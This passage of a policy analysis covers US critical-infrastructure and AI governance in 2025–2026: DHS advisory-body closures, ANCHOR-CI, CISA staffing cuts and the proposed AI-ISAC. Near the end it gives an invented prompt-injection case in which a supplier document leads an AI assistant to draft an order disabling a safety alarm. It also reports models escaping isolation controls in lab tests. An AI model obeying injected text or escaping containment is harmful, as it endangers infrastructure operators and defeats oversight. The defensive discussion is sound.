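Noem abolished the board itself on 7 March, so a later Secretary who wanted such a board would have to create a new one. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), published on 13 March, lists eight bodies that the department had closed. They included the partnership council and the Homeland Security Science and Technology Advisory Committee, which gave the department outside scientific advice. The rest dealt with subjects such as universities, tribal governments and data privacy.

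DHS said it was acting in accordance with Executive Order 14217, *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy*, which Trump had signed on 19 February. The order gave three of his White House assistants 30 days to recommend more advisory committees for him to end as unnecessary. DHS closed its eight bodies two weeks before that deadline, using its own powers under the advisory committee law and the Homeland Security Act. It said the closures were in the department's best interest and gave no separate reason for any of the eight.

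The revocation of Executive Order 14110 may still have mattered, because it probably removed a legal obstacle to closing the AI Safety and Security Board. Under the rules of the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees, an agency head may close a discretionary committee but not one required by statute or presidential directive. The board was a required committee while Biden's order was in force. By March 2025 it no longer was, and DHS described it as discretionary.

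The other bodies on the list fit this explanation. In January 2025, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, compiled a table of DHS committees that includes seven of the eight bodies. Of those seven, he listed only the AI board as created by a President. His table also includes three other presidential committees. All three rested on orders that Trump had not revoked, and DHS closed none of them in March.

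No official has confirmed this reading. If it is right, Noem could have left the board empty indefinitely while Biden's order was in force, but Trump would have had to cancel the requirement before she could abolish it. The practical difference might have been small, because an empty board gives no advice and the administration was willing to close bodies that had no connection with Biden's AI policy.

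### The protest from the Senate

Peters wrote to Noem on 29 January, between the first and second steps. He accepted that every President has a right to his own advisers but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss the existing ones with no qualified replacements ready. He asked her to reinstate them or quickly appoint others.

Peters's strongest argument was that Congress had required many of the committees by law. The Coast Guard, for example, must have an advisory committee on piloting ships through the Great Lakes, and that committee could hardly function without members. The argument did not apply to the AI Safety and Security Board, which no statute required. Peters mentioned the board only in a table attached to his letter, where he still gave Executive Order 14110 as its authority nine days after the revocation.

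He was more concerned about the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and outside experts who investigated major cyber incidents and recommended ways to prevent more. Huffman had removed its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telecommunications companies. DHS did not include the board in the March closures. Biden had created it in an earlier order on cybersecurity, and it was not part of the work under Executive Order 14110, though it would have been an obvious choice to investigate a serious cyber attack that involved AI.

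No public reply from Noem is known, so the department's justification remains the one in Huffman's memo. The argument about wasted resources is weak for the partnership council. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) put the cost of running it at about five full-time staff and $1.1 million a year, and representatives from outside the federal government served without pay.

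### What the partnership council did

The partnership council was mostly a legal arrangement for holding meetings. Its members were the companies' sector coordinating councils, the matching councils of federal, state and local officials, and a few cross-sector groups. DHS created it in March 2006 and exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Mayorkas had renewed it for two years in September 2024, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024).

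Without an exemption, the act applies when officials meet regularly with the same outside group to get its collective advice. A CISA guide for participants (2024) explained that those meetings would have been open to the public, and any sensitive information a company presented would have become public automatically. A water utility would be unwise to describe a weakness in its control system at such a meeting.

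The exemption came with some supervision. Before each meeting, a CISA official checked that the agenda fell within the council's purpose, and CISA normally posted a short version of the agenda online. A second official attended and admitted only members and invited experts. CISA kept records, which the public could request under the Freedom of Information Act, although that law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and details that could endanger people.

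Companies needed this arrangement only to advise the government jointly. Without it, an agency could still brief a whole sector, and a single company could still call its sector agency about a problem. But in March 2025, sectors and their agencies lost the established way to discuss a problem repeatedly and agree on what the government should do.

CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, by a former CISA official, notes that other forums survived. CISA still had its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency had their own centers. The article argues that none of these replaced the sector councils as a steady place to work out policy. The former official also recalls that the councils could be stagnant, that their recommendations varied in quality, and that some sectors' rules made it hard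 for new members to join.

There is some evidence that industries stopped sharing information with the government. Several industry representatives said their sectors no longer discussed certain sensitive issues with the government, Smart Cities Dive reports. The oil and natural gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings until DHS could restore legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

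None of these published examples concerns AI, so the effect on AI risk work must be inferred. The inference is fairly strong for the yearly sector assessments, because the agencies relied on the sector councils in 2024 and still lacked data on how companies used AI.

After 7 March 2025, DHS had neither the partnership council nor the AI Safety and Security Board. Closing the board at the same time made the loss of the council worse, because the council could collect problems from the companies that used AI and the board could raise them with the companies that built it.

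### ANCHOR-CI, the 2026 successor

DHS under Noem did not confirm until January 2026 that it was working on a replacement for the partnership council. Smart Cities Dive attributes part of the delay since then to turmoil in the DHS leadership. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* cites a source who said that Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor as Secretary, was sympathetic to companies that felt the department had abandoned them.

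DHS formally established the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) on 1 July 2026, almost sixteen months after it closed the partnership council. CISA manages the new body. In its announcement, reproduced in HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*, CISA promises to include a wider range of companies.

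| Feature | Partnership council | ANCHOR-CI |
|---|---|---|
| In operation | March 2006 to March 2025 | From July 2026, for two years unless the Secretary extends it |
| Types of council | Sector, government and cross-sector | Sector (including government), cross-sector, industry and regional |
| Choice of company members | Sector councils chose their own | CISA's director approves or removes members and can appoint more |
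| Meetings | Normally closed, with agendas posted | Closed, with agendas posted |
| Freedom of Information Act | Applied | Applies |
| Rules on ethics and records | In the charter | Not in the founding notice; expected in later bylaws |

#### Who can join

AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure* reports that membership is open to companies that own or operate infrastructure, organizations responsible for securing it, and governments at every level. CISA can also admit companies from emerging industries. The regional councils are new and reflect the administration's wish to give states and localities more responsibility for protecting infrastructure.

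People disagree about CISA's larger role. FDD thinks it could let the agency assemble the right people faster during a threat, without waiting for an industry to reach a consensus. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official who now runs a nonprofit for cooperation between sectors, argues in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that the old councils were good places for candid discussion because they were independent. She adds that the founding notice left out much of the detail in the old charter, so companies could not yet tell how CISA would choose members or which councils it would set up first.

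Central control has a clear advantage for AI because CISA can now appoint the leading AI developers directly. These developers do not fit neatly into any of the 16 sectors, and under the old system they would generally have needed an existing council to admit them. It is harder to predict whether power companies and hospitals will speak as openly in front of members the government has picked.

#### What legal protection it gives

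Mullin exempted ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, again citing the sensitivity of the subject. DHS had given the old partnership council the same exemption, although CyberScoop's report describes the treatment of public transparency laws as a key difference between the two bodies.

Sources disagree more sharply about liability, meaning a company's exposure to lawsuits or penalties over what it reveals. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks the old council's liability protections, while FDD writes that it preserves the legal protections of its predecessor. *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), from the water industry's information-sharing group, WaterISAC, calls the liability protections one of the old council's most important features. Before DHS released its plan, Adrienne Lotto of the American Public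 Power Association told Congress that these protections were critical to open dialogue, according to CyberScoop.

The old charter supports FDD's position. In 2022 DHS exempted the partnership council from the open-meetings law but granted its members no immunity from lawsuits, regulators or antitrust law. DHS told companies to mark sensitive information for protection under other federal laws. CISA described the changes in the 2024 renewal as administrative updates and clarifications, so DHS probably did not add a liability shield then. The industry groups may be using "liability protections" loosely to mean that closed meetings kept companies' admissions out of public view, which ANCHOR-CI also offers.

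Their underlying worry is still reasonable. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health sector's information-sharing group, told Smart Cities Dive that legal exposure often stops companies from describing sensitive incidents. Closed meetings do not solve this problem, especially when the officials attending come from an agency that regulates the company.

#### Whether it covers AI

CISA did not mention AI in its announcement, but DHS's stated purpose for the councils is broad enough to include it. CyberScoop quotes that purpose as reviewing current threats, discussing vulnerabilities and recommending ways to make infrastructure and cyberspace more resilient. The cross-sector councils can take up any emerging threat that affects several sectors, and the former CISA official writing in CyberScoop suggests that one could cover AI. Murray also lists AI among the problems that rarely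 stay within a single sector.

CISA could set up an AI council under ANCHOR-CI without new authority, but it is not required to and is not known to have done so. The administration had already proposed a separate center for sharing information on AI threats, the AI-ISAC, which may be one reason CISA gave ANCHOR-CI no specific AI task. The AI Safety and Security Board, by comparison, dealt only with AI and included the leading developers as members.

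#### Whether it has met

No ANCHOR-CI meeting was publicly known by early December 2026, five months after the launch. CISA has to post an agenda for each meeting, so the lack of reports suggests a slow start, though a short agenda on a government website could easily go unnoticed.

CISA has meanwhile been talking to companies directly. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said in November 2026 that it had picked about 100 infrastructure companies for talks on strengthening their systems (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). CISA began with companies whose services matter most to the economy, public safety and defense, then narrowed the list using five to six years of intelligence on what foreign hackers seemed to value. The talks cover subjects such as isolating systems during an attack and recovering afterwards.

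Starks does not mention ANCHOR-CI when discussing these talks, which probably do not depend on it, since conversations with individual companies are not group advice. The talks can help a port or a power company prepare for an attack, whether or not the attacker uses AI. They are less useful for finding a weakness that many companies share because they bought the same AI model, unless CISA asks each company about it and compares the answers.

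## How did the cuts at CISA affect its work on AI risk?

CISA lost about a third of its employees between September 2024 and March 2026. Its first chief AI officer resigned in February 2025, and the administration twice proposed deep cuts to the center that analyzes risks shared by several sectors. CISA probably knows less about AI risk to infrastructure than it would with its old staff, but no one has published a measurement of the effect.

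The staff cuts were separate from the revocation of Executive Order 14110. The administration wanted a smaller CISA largely because of the agency's earlier work on elections and online misinformation.

### How many people left

CISA grew quickly under Biden and then shrank even faster. The counts below come from the Congressional Research Service, except the one for February 2026, which acting director Madhu Gottumukkala gave to a House subcommittee (Gottumukkala (2026), in *Testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala*).

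| Date | CISA employees |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | 2,392 |
| September 2024 | 3,395 |
| September 2025 | 3,178 |
| February 2026 | 2,341 |
| March 2026 | 2,285 |

CISA's staff losses began with dismissals in February 2025. In April, DHS expanded its voluntary departure program to include early retirement and, for some employees, a payment of up to $25,000. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025) report this in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*, citing a memo they saw. A source also told them that CISA wanted to remove about 1,300 people.

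By March 2026 CISA had 1,110 fewer employees than in September 2024, and fewer than it had in 2021. The official count had hardly changed by September 2025, but it still included people who had taken deferred resignation. They stayed on the payroll until the fiscal year ended on 30 September (Defense One, 2025), though many had probably stopped working months earlier.

### What the administration requested and what Congress enacted

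| Fiscal year | Funding | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $2.87 billion | 3,732 |
| 2026, requested | $2.38 billion | 2,649 |
| 2026, enacted | $2.61 billion | Not yet reported in June 2026 |
| 2027, requested | $2.49 billion | 2,865 |

For fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut $495 million and 1,083 positions from CISA, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Congress cut a little more than half that much money. The House Appropriations Committee's *Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, a summary of the bill, describes the reductions as cuts to redundant, unauthorized or duplicative programs, so at least some of the cuts had support in Congress.

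Congress also tried to stop the loss of staff. The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, directed CISA to keep enough people to carry out its legal duties, including its support for the sector risk management agencies. It added $20 million for critical hires, split equally among threat hunting, vulnerability management, federal network monitoring, security programs, and field advisers. If each new employee costs about $200,000 a year, the money would pay for about 100 people.

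These instructions became law on 30 April 2026, seven months into the fiscal year. By then, departures had cut CISA more deeply than the administration's 2026 budget request would have. The agency had 2,285 employees, and the request would have paid for 2,649 positions. Even if CISA had filled only 91 percent of those positions, its rate in September 2024, it would have had about 2,400 employees.

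The fiscal 2027 request would eliminate 867 of CISA's 3,732 positions. The fiscal 2026 request proposed eliminating 1,083 from the same total, so the two cuts are not cumulative. The 2027 request would leave CISA with 216 more positions than the 2026 request.

The size of the proposed 2027 funding cut also depends on the baseline. The Office of Management and Budget put it at $707 million, while another budget document put it at $361 million. SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump’s fiscal 2027 budget* suggests that the two documents may have used different baselines because DHS did not yet have its 2026 budget. The request is $118 million, or 4.5 percent, below what Congress enacted four weeks later.

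### Why the administration wanted a smaller agency

The Office of Management and Budget defined CISA's core mission as defending federal networks and making critical infrastructure more secure and resilient. It accused the agency of being "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems," and of poor management and self-promotion. The censorship complaint goes back to the 2020 election, when CISA worked with technology companies against online misinformation. Senator Rand Paul wanted to abolish the agency for what he called its censorship of conservative views. In April 2025 Trump ordered a review of everything CISA had done in the previous six years.

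Gottumukkala made the same argument in February 2026, telling the House subcommittee that CISA's work now matched its original purpose in law. He listed three emergency directives issued in 2025 to protect federal networks, and 257 additions to the agency's catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

The argument about the core mission may justify ending the work on misinformation, but not cutting the analysis of AI risks to power or water systems, because that analysis fits the administration's own definition of the mission. The budget office also described stakeholder engagement, or work with outside organizations, as part of a censorship "hub," but it gave no example of censorship by the staff who work with infrastructure companies.

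In private, Gottumukkala was less positive. In a memo of 5 November 2025, obtained by Cybersecurity Dive, he told employees that the loss of personnel had limited CISA's ability to support national security and the administration's priorities, and that about 40 percent of positions in key mission areas were vacant. The memo is the best evidence that the cuts harmed CISA's work in general, because he led the agency and had reason to defend the administration's record.

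Democrats in Congress have mostly asked for information. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner pressed CISA on whether the cuts had weakened its support for states (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). In August, Representative Bennie Thompson and other House Democrats asked GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's ability to do its job. They wrote that little was known about what the cuts had done or how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

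### Which cuts touched AI risk

#### The National Risk Management Center

The most important cuts for AI risk were probably those to the National Risk Management Center, CISA's hub for analyzing threats to infrastructure. In its fiscal 2026 request, the administration proposed cutting $97.4 million, or 73 percent of the center's funding. Seventy of the center's positions were already vacant. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025) quotes the official reason for the largest part of the cut, which was to end "initiative planning and coordination efforts" and have the center support the sector agencies.

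Under the fiscal 2027 request, one part of the center, the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, would lose $18.5 million, most of its budget, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It develops software to study risks that cross from one sector to another, including those from emerging technologies. Another part, which also does strategic analysis, would lose more than half of its $64 million. The administration did ask for $5 million for the national risk register that Trump ordered in March 2025.

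More help for the sector agencies could improve their assessments. But someone still has to compare the sectors to find shared weaknesses, and the center is the obvious part of CISA to do that.

Congress did not close the center, and appropriators still gave it its own instructions for fiscal 2026. It is unclear how many analysts remain or whether any work on AI.

#### The chief AI officer

CISA named Lisa Einstein its first chief AI officer in 2024. CISA said that she had led its AI work since 2023 and that the appointment reflected its commitment to helping infrastructure companies adopt AI safely. According to her Stanford HAI biography, *Lisa Einstein*, her two main tasks were to bring AI tools into the agency responsibly and to find and reduce the risks that AI posed to infrastructure. She had also led the development of the AI roadmap that CISA archived in 2025.

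Einstein resigned in February 2025, the month after the revocation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025). Her resignation is not evidence that CISA decided to eliminate her position, but no successor is publicly known. If nobody took over her work on AI risk to infrastructure, CISA lost the one senior official whose job description explicitly included it.

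#### The staff who worked with the sectors

The Stakeholder Engagement Division manages CISA's partnerships with infrastructure companies. The fiscal 2026 budget request would have cut the division's funding by 62 percent and removed 127 positions, and the 2027 request would close the division.

The proposed cuts are probably less harmful to AI work than they sound. Most of the positions to be cut in the 2026 proposal belonged to teams that supported advisory councils or dealt with foreign governments. The 2027 request would keep the team that helps the eight sectors CISA leads, move it elsewhere in the agency and give it $6.6 million more. It would also add eight positions to help the other sector agencies. These are the staff most likely to help with any new round of AI assessments.

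The budget does not show how many experienced people have left the team. Cybersecurity Dive reported in November 2025 that travel restrictions and staff turnover had damaged CISA's relationships with industry. A larger budget can pay for new staff, but they would have to rebuild those relationships.

#### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

Evidence of how the cuts affected AI work is thinnest for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the partnership that produced the January 2025 playbook on sharing information about AI incidents. The administration proposed cutting the partnership's budget by $14 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027, it proposed saving about $29 million across the partnership and a related data program, and said the savings would come from cheaper contracts. Neither proposal is specific to AI. The playbook has no known update, possibly because of the cuts, a change in priorities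 or neglect.

### Less contact with states and utilities

CISA stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center at the end of September 2025. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs the center, which state and local governments use to exchange warnings about cyber attacks.

CISA's own field staff shrank too. Cybersecurity Dive found that state coordinators and regional advisers, who visit local governments and utilities, were among the groups hit hardest by layoffs and departures. The 2027 budget request would remove another 71 field advisers but add 53 state coordinators, most of them junior. It would also cut about 60 percent, or as many as 240, of the simulated attacks that CISA carries out to find weaknesses in infrastructure companies' systems.

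Congress has resisted some of the cuts. Appropriators ordered CISA to keep at least ten regional offices and at least one cybersecurity adviser dedicated to each state or territory. The administration can point to the grants DHS offered in 2025, which included $91.7 million for states and territories and $12.1 million for tribal governments.

Although none of these programs was specifically about AI, they could help CISA learn about new kinds of AI-assisted attacks. A small utility may be among the first to face such an attack, and CISA is more likely to hear about it if someone at the utility knows whom to call. A grant can pay for better equipment, but it does not give CISA this information.

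### The funding lapses

DHS went without regular funding twice in fiscal 2026, for about six weeks from 1 October and for almost eleven weeks from 14 February. Together the lapses covered 17 of the fiscal year's first 30 weeks.

Before the second lapse, Gottumukkala told the House subcommittee that CISA planned to keep 888 of its 2,341 employees at work. They could respond to imminent threats, share urgent information about vulnerabilities and run the 24-hour operations center. The agency would stop all strategic planning and not develop cybersecurity guidance or new technical capabilities. He said work on prevention and preparedness was hard to defend as essential during a shutdown because it seldom involves an immediate threat.

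Most AI risk work, such as writing a method for estimating how likely an AI system is to fail, can be postponed. The lapses therefore probably interrupted AI work more than they interrupted the response to attacks, though CISA has not published a list of delayed projects.

The effect of the shutdowns on staffing is harder to isolate. Secretary Mullin told Congress that DHS as a whole lost about 8 percent of its workforce over the shutdowns, GovCIO reported. CISA's official count fell by 28 percent between September 2025 and March 2026, but deferred resignations probably explain much of that drop.

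### Whether CISA now knows less about AI risk

The cuts may have weakened CISA's work on AI risk, because the 2024 assessments took staff time and outside contacts, and the agency has since lost much of both. The officials who did the assessments also saw what went wrong in the first round, and their successors may have to learn it for themselves.

The effect of the cuts on this work can be overstated. The gaps in those assessments showed that CISA did not understand AI risk well even when it was close to fully staffed. DHS has said GAO's recommendation on the assessments remains open because of a policy review, rather than a staff shortage. CISA also continued to publish AI security guidance with the National Security Agency in 2026.

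The agency's interest in AI has narrowed as well as shrunk. Nick Andersen, who followed Gottumukkala as acting director, said in September 2026 that infrastructure operators feared being overwhelmed by the software flaws that AI was finding in their systems, and that CISA wanted to help them decide which to fix first (Cybersecurity Dive). This work is urgent and deals with attackers who use AI, but it does much less about attacks on AI systems or failures in a company's own AI, which the April 2024 guidelines also covered. For example, a water utility could fix every known flaw in its software and still have an AI system that gets chemical doses wrong.

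In the explanatory statement, congressional appropriators gave CISA 90 days, until 29 July 2026, to brief them on emergency preparedness in sectors that use AI, including its risk assessments and its planning before incidents. No public record of the briefing is known. If it took place, the appropriations committees may know more about this than anyone outside government.

### Rebuilding with generalists

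CISA started planning to hire again within a year of the first dismissals. In a November 2025 memo, Gottumukkala called for recruiting by the end of fiscal 2026, mainly to prepare for a possible conflict with China. In June 2026 Mullin told lawmakers that he wanted to hire about 600 people, and by September about 250 people had tentative offers and were waiting for a start date.

Adding 600 people to the March 2026 workforce would give CISA 2,885 employees, almost exactly the number of positions in the fiscal 2027 request. The plan would therefore staff the smaller agency that the administration wants and leave CISA about 500 people short of its 2024 size. Andersen's first priority was the three divisions that handle cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications, followed by field advisers and support offices. He did not mention AI specialists or the risk center among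 his priorities.

Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, reports that Andersen is also looking for people with broad knowledge who can "pivot from day to day," because the agency has limited resources. Andersen has argued that organizing everything by sector may not suit risks that affect several sectors at once. According to CyberScoop, he told another audience that the government should not follow its list of lead agencies too rigidly.

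Someone who works with both hospitals and railroads may notice a shared AI risk that two specialists would miss. But the 2024 assessments mainly lacked estimates of likelihood, which require detailed knowledge of the system being assessed. For example, only someone who understands water treatment can estimate how often a wrong chlorine reading would get past a plant's other safeguards.

A generalist at CISA could ask the Environmental Protection Agency about water or the Department of Energy about the power grid. But CISA is itself the lead agency for eight sectors, including communications, dams and information technology. For those sectors, it would have to get that knowledge from the companies while it is still rebuilding its relations with them.

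These plans may change again. In October 2026 CISA published a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The agency may therefore not decide which services to keep until late 2027.

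## What did the AI Action Plan bring back, and does the information-sharing center exist?

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 brought back part of the government's work on AI and critical infrastructure, but only as recommendations without deadlines. The administration proposed a center (the AI-ISAC) where companies and agencies would share information on threats to AI, DHS guidance on AI vulnerabilities, and better plans for responding to AI incidents. It did not revive the yearly sector assessments or the AI Safety and Security Board. By early December 2026, the center had not publicly opened.

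In July 2026 the Treasury and other agencies launched a different body, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which deals with flaws in software. Its job is narrower than the one proposed for the AI-ISAC. Companies that share information with the government depend on a 2015 law that expires on 11 December 2026.

### A plan made of recommendations

Trump had asked for an action plan in Executive Order 14179, the January 2025 order that also started the review of Biden's AI policies. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. The American National Standards Institute's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 federal actions in three groups: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

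CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* describes the plan as focused on the near term and notes that officials drew on more than 10,000 responses to a public request for ideas. Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, turning some of its recommendations into instructions. The orders covered permits for data centers, exports of American AI, and political bias in the AI that agencies buy. None of them dealt with threats to critical infrastructure, so the plan's items on those threats remained recommendations.

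Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave most tasks someone responsible, a deadline and often a recipient. The Action Plan names lead agencies for many of its items, but its infrastructure security items have no deadlines, so an agency could leave one undone for years without being late. White House recommendations still carry weight, however, and the deadlines in Biden's order did not protect its unfinished work from being dropped.

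The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists the revocation of Executive Order 14110 among the administration's steps against red tape, because the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." But some of the plan's security recommendations resemble voluntary work that agencies did under Biden.

### The infrastructure security items

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration argued in the plan that AI tools can keep infrastructure companies ahead of attackers, but that the AI systems themselves then become targets. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, it wrote that AI in safety-critical or homeland security uses should be able to alert people to attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.

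The table sets the main proposals beside their nearest predecessors.

| Proposal | Lead | Nearest predecessor | Known result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | DHS, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director | CISA's January 2025 playbook on sharing AI incident information | Not publicly open |
| Guidance for companies on AI vulnerabilities and threats | DHS | DHS infrastructure guidelines, April 2024 | Some related guidance from CISA and the National Security Agency |
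| Sharing AI vulnerabilities known to agencies with companies | Federal agencies | January 2025 order on cybersecurity | No public record |
| AI in incident response plans | NIST and CISA | CISA's 2021 response playbooks for federal agencies | No revised playbooks known |

The AI-ISAC would go further than CISA's playbook, because a standing center would have members, analysts and a regular flow of warnings.

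The Action Plan's proposed guidance covers vulnerabilities and threats specific to AI. It is narrower than the 2024 guidelines, which also covered failures in a company's own AI, so a chemical dosing system that fails without an attacker might fall outside it. However, DHS would have to maintain the new guidance, and it does not appear to have maintained the 2024 guidelines.

The administration wanted CISA to revise the playbooks federal agencies follow during a cyber attack, and to have security staff consult AI officials. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI in the Cyber Trenches* argues that companies and governments lack good tools for handling these incidents, and that planning would help keep critical services running when an AI system fails or someone manipulates it.

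Under an ordinary response plan, staff might disconnect an infected computer and restore yesterday's backup. If an attacker has been poisoning a model's data for six months, yesterday's backup is poisoned too. Staff would need to identify the last sound version of the model and know whether they can run the plant without the model.

None of these items would fill the gap that GAO found in the 2024 sector assessments. A utility could use them to learn about attacks that had already happened elsewhere, but no agency would have to estimate how likely an AI failure is in each sector. The plan's sections on testing AI models and screening DNA orders deal with separate risks.

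### The June 2025 order on cybersecurity

On 6 June 2025, seven weeks before the Action Plan, Trump gave agencies one related instruction that did have a deadline. It was in Executive Order 14306, which amended a cybersecurity order that Biden had signed four days before leaving office and that Trump had not revoked in January.

The amended text gave the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to include AI software vulnerabilities and compromises in their normal processes for managing vulnerabilities. They had to track, report and respond to incidents, and share "indicators of compromise" for AI systems, which are traces of a break-in, such as a suspicious file or network address.

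Biden's original version contained almost the same duty with an earlier deadline. Trump kept it while removing other parts of the order, which is good evidence that his administration objected more to particular policies than to AI security work itself. The Action Plan encouraged agencies to share AI vulnerability information as part of carrying out the June order.

This duty overlaps with the purpose of the AI-ISAC, but it covers only what the three departments do with information they have. It does not create a place for hospitals or AI developers to report problems. There is no public record of whether the departments met the November 2025 deadline. They could have finished the work without announcing it, since much of it would be changes to internal systems.

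### How an information-sharing center works

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets organizations, including competitors, warn each other about attacks. Most ISACs serve one sector, such as water, finance or health care. The government usually takes part without running them. Visner (2026), who chairs the board of the Space ISAC, told a House subcommittee that industry and academic members lead that center and provide most of its money, as is normal for ISACs.

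Suppose a power company uses an AI assistant to read maintenance reports and draft work orders. An attacker hides instructions in a supplier's document, and the assistant drafts an order to switch off a safety alarm. An engineer notices in time. In this invented case, an ISAC would work roughly as follows:

1. The company sends the ISAC a description of the attack and a copy of the document, and asks it to keep the company's name private.
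2. The ISAC's analysts confirm what happened and compare it with reports from other members and the government. Two similar cases elsewhere would suggest a campaign.
3. The analysts send members an alert that explains the method, lists signs to look for, and recommends a fix, such as stopping the assistant from acting on text in outside documents.
4. Members check their own systems and report anything they find. The ISAC updates the alert and passes it to other ISACs and to CISA.

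The first step is voluntary, so the process depends on companies trusting the center and getting something useful back. Denise Anderson, who runs the health sector's ISAC, makes that point in Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*.

The example also shows a weakness in organizing ISACs by sector. The company that built the assistant's underlying model may be best able to block the attack for every customer, but it may not belong to the power sector's ISAC or hear about the alert.

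### From proposal to an unfinished memo

The first detailed news of the AI-ISAC came more than six months after the Action Plan. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told an industry conference that officials and companies were still discussing the best approach. He told reporters afterwards that the proposal was a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*.

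Andersen said officials did not want to duplicate what companies already had and needed to balance leadership between government and industry. The leadership problem arises because the plan put DHS in charge of a kind of organization that members normally run. A DHS-led center could bring in classified intelligence more easily, but an AI company might hesitate to describe an embarrassing failure to a government department.

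Relying on federal money also looked risky, because CISA had recently stopped funding the ISAC for state and local governments, two months after the White House proposed the AI-ISAC.

Nothing public suggests that the memo led to a launch. In March, CNAS (2026), a Washington security research institute, still described the AI-ISAC as something the Action Plan called for. In July, CyberScoop listed no story on the subject newer than its February report. An ISAC has to recruit members, so it could hardly open unnoticed, and the lack of news is fairly strong evidence that the center does not exist. It is much weaker evidence that officials have dropped the idea, because a memo can circulate among agencies for a long time.

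An organization separate from the federal center was using the name "AI-ISAC" before the Action Plan, which is one source of confusion. The podcast Redefining CyberSecurity interviewed Sidney Pearl as its executive director.

Andersen had said he wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel a need for "a separate, parallel group," Cybersecurity Dive reported. But in May 2026 eight telecommunications companies, including AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon, founded a private ISAC, partly to deal with AI-powered attacks, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026). It covers only their sector, but it was announced and began operating while the federal proposal was still a memo. Anderson has also said that the National Council of ISACs, which she chairs, was considering its own cross-sector group.

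### Whether existing centers could do the job

The information technology sector's ISAC (IT-ISAC) opposed a new center soon after the Action Plan appeared. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* welcomed the government's interest in sharing more intelligence but argued that AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and that there is no ISAC for phishing or custom malware. In IT-ISAC's view, an ISAC is useful because it looks at every threat to its members and tells them which to deal with first, which a center for one technique could not do.

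IT-ISAC also argued that agencies can already share any information they have about AI threats without spending time and money on a new organization, because the government and the ISACs have trusted ways to send each other sensitive intelligence. IT-ISAC members regularly discuss AI threats in its technical committee and in dedicated forums, and the sector centers exchange information through their national council.

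This argument is convincing for attacks that use AI. A hospital needs to know how to recognize a fake invoice whether a person or a model wrote it. A new center could compete with IT-ISAC for members and attention, but that conflict of interest does not make its argument wrong.

It works less well for attacks on AI systems, which were a large part of the administration's concern. Companies in many sectors may depend on the same AI model. If an attacker found a way around its safety limits, the developer would need reports from all of those companies, and each would need the developer's fix. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC built around a technology rather than a sector. The need to share reports and fixes across sectors is the main reason to build one that way.

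AI companies also have information that their customers lack. CNAS describes an attack in which people played only a strategic, supervisory role, and which Anthropic discovered by monitoring its own systems. The ISACs for the likely targets' sectors would not have had that information unless Anthropic or the government shared it.

In a more unusual case in July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had escaped isolation controls during internal security tests and compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The AI was neither a criminal's tool nor the target, and it is hard to say which sector's ISAC should have issued the warning.

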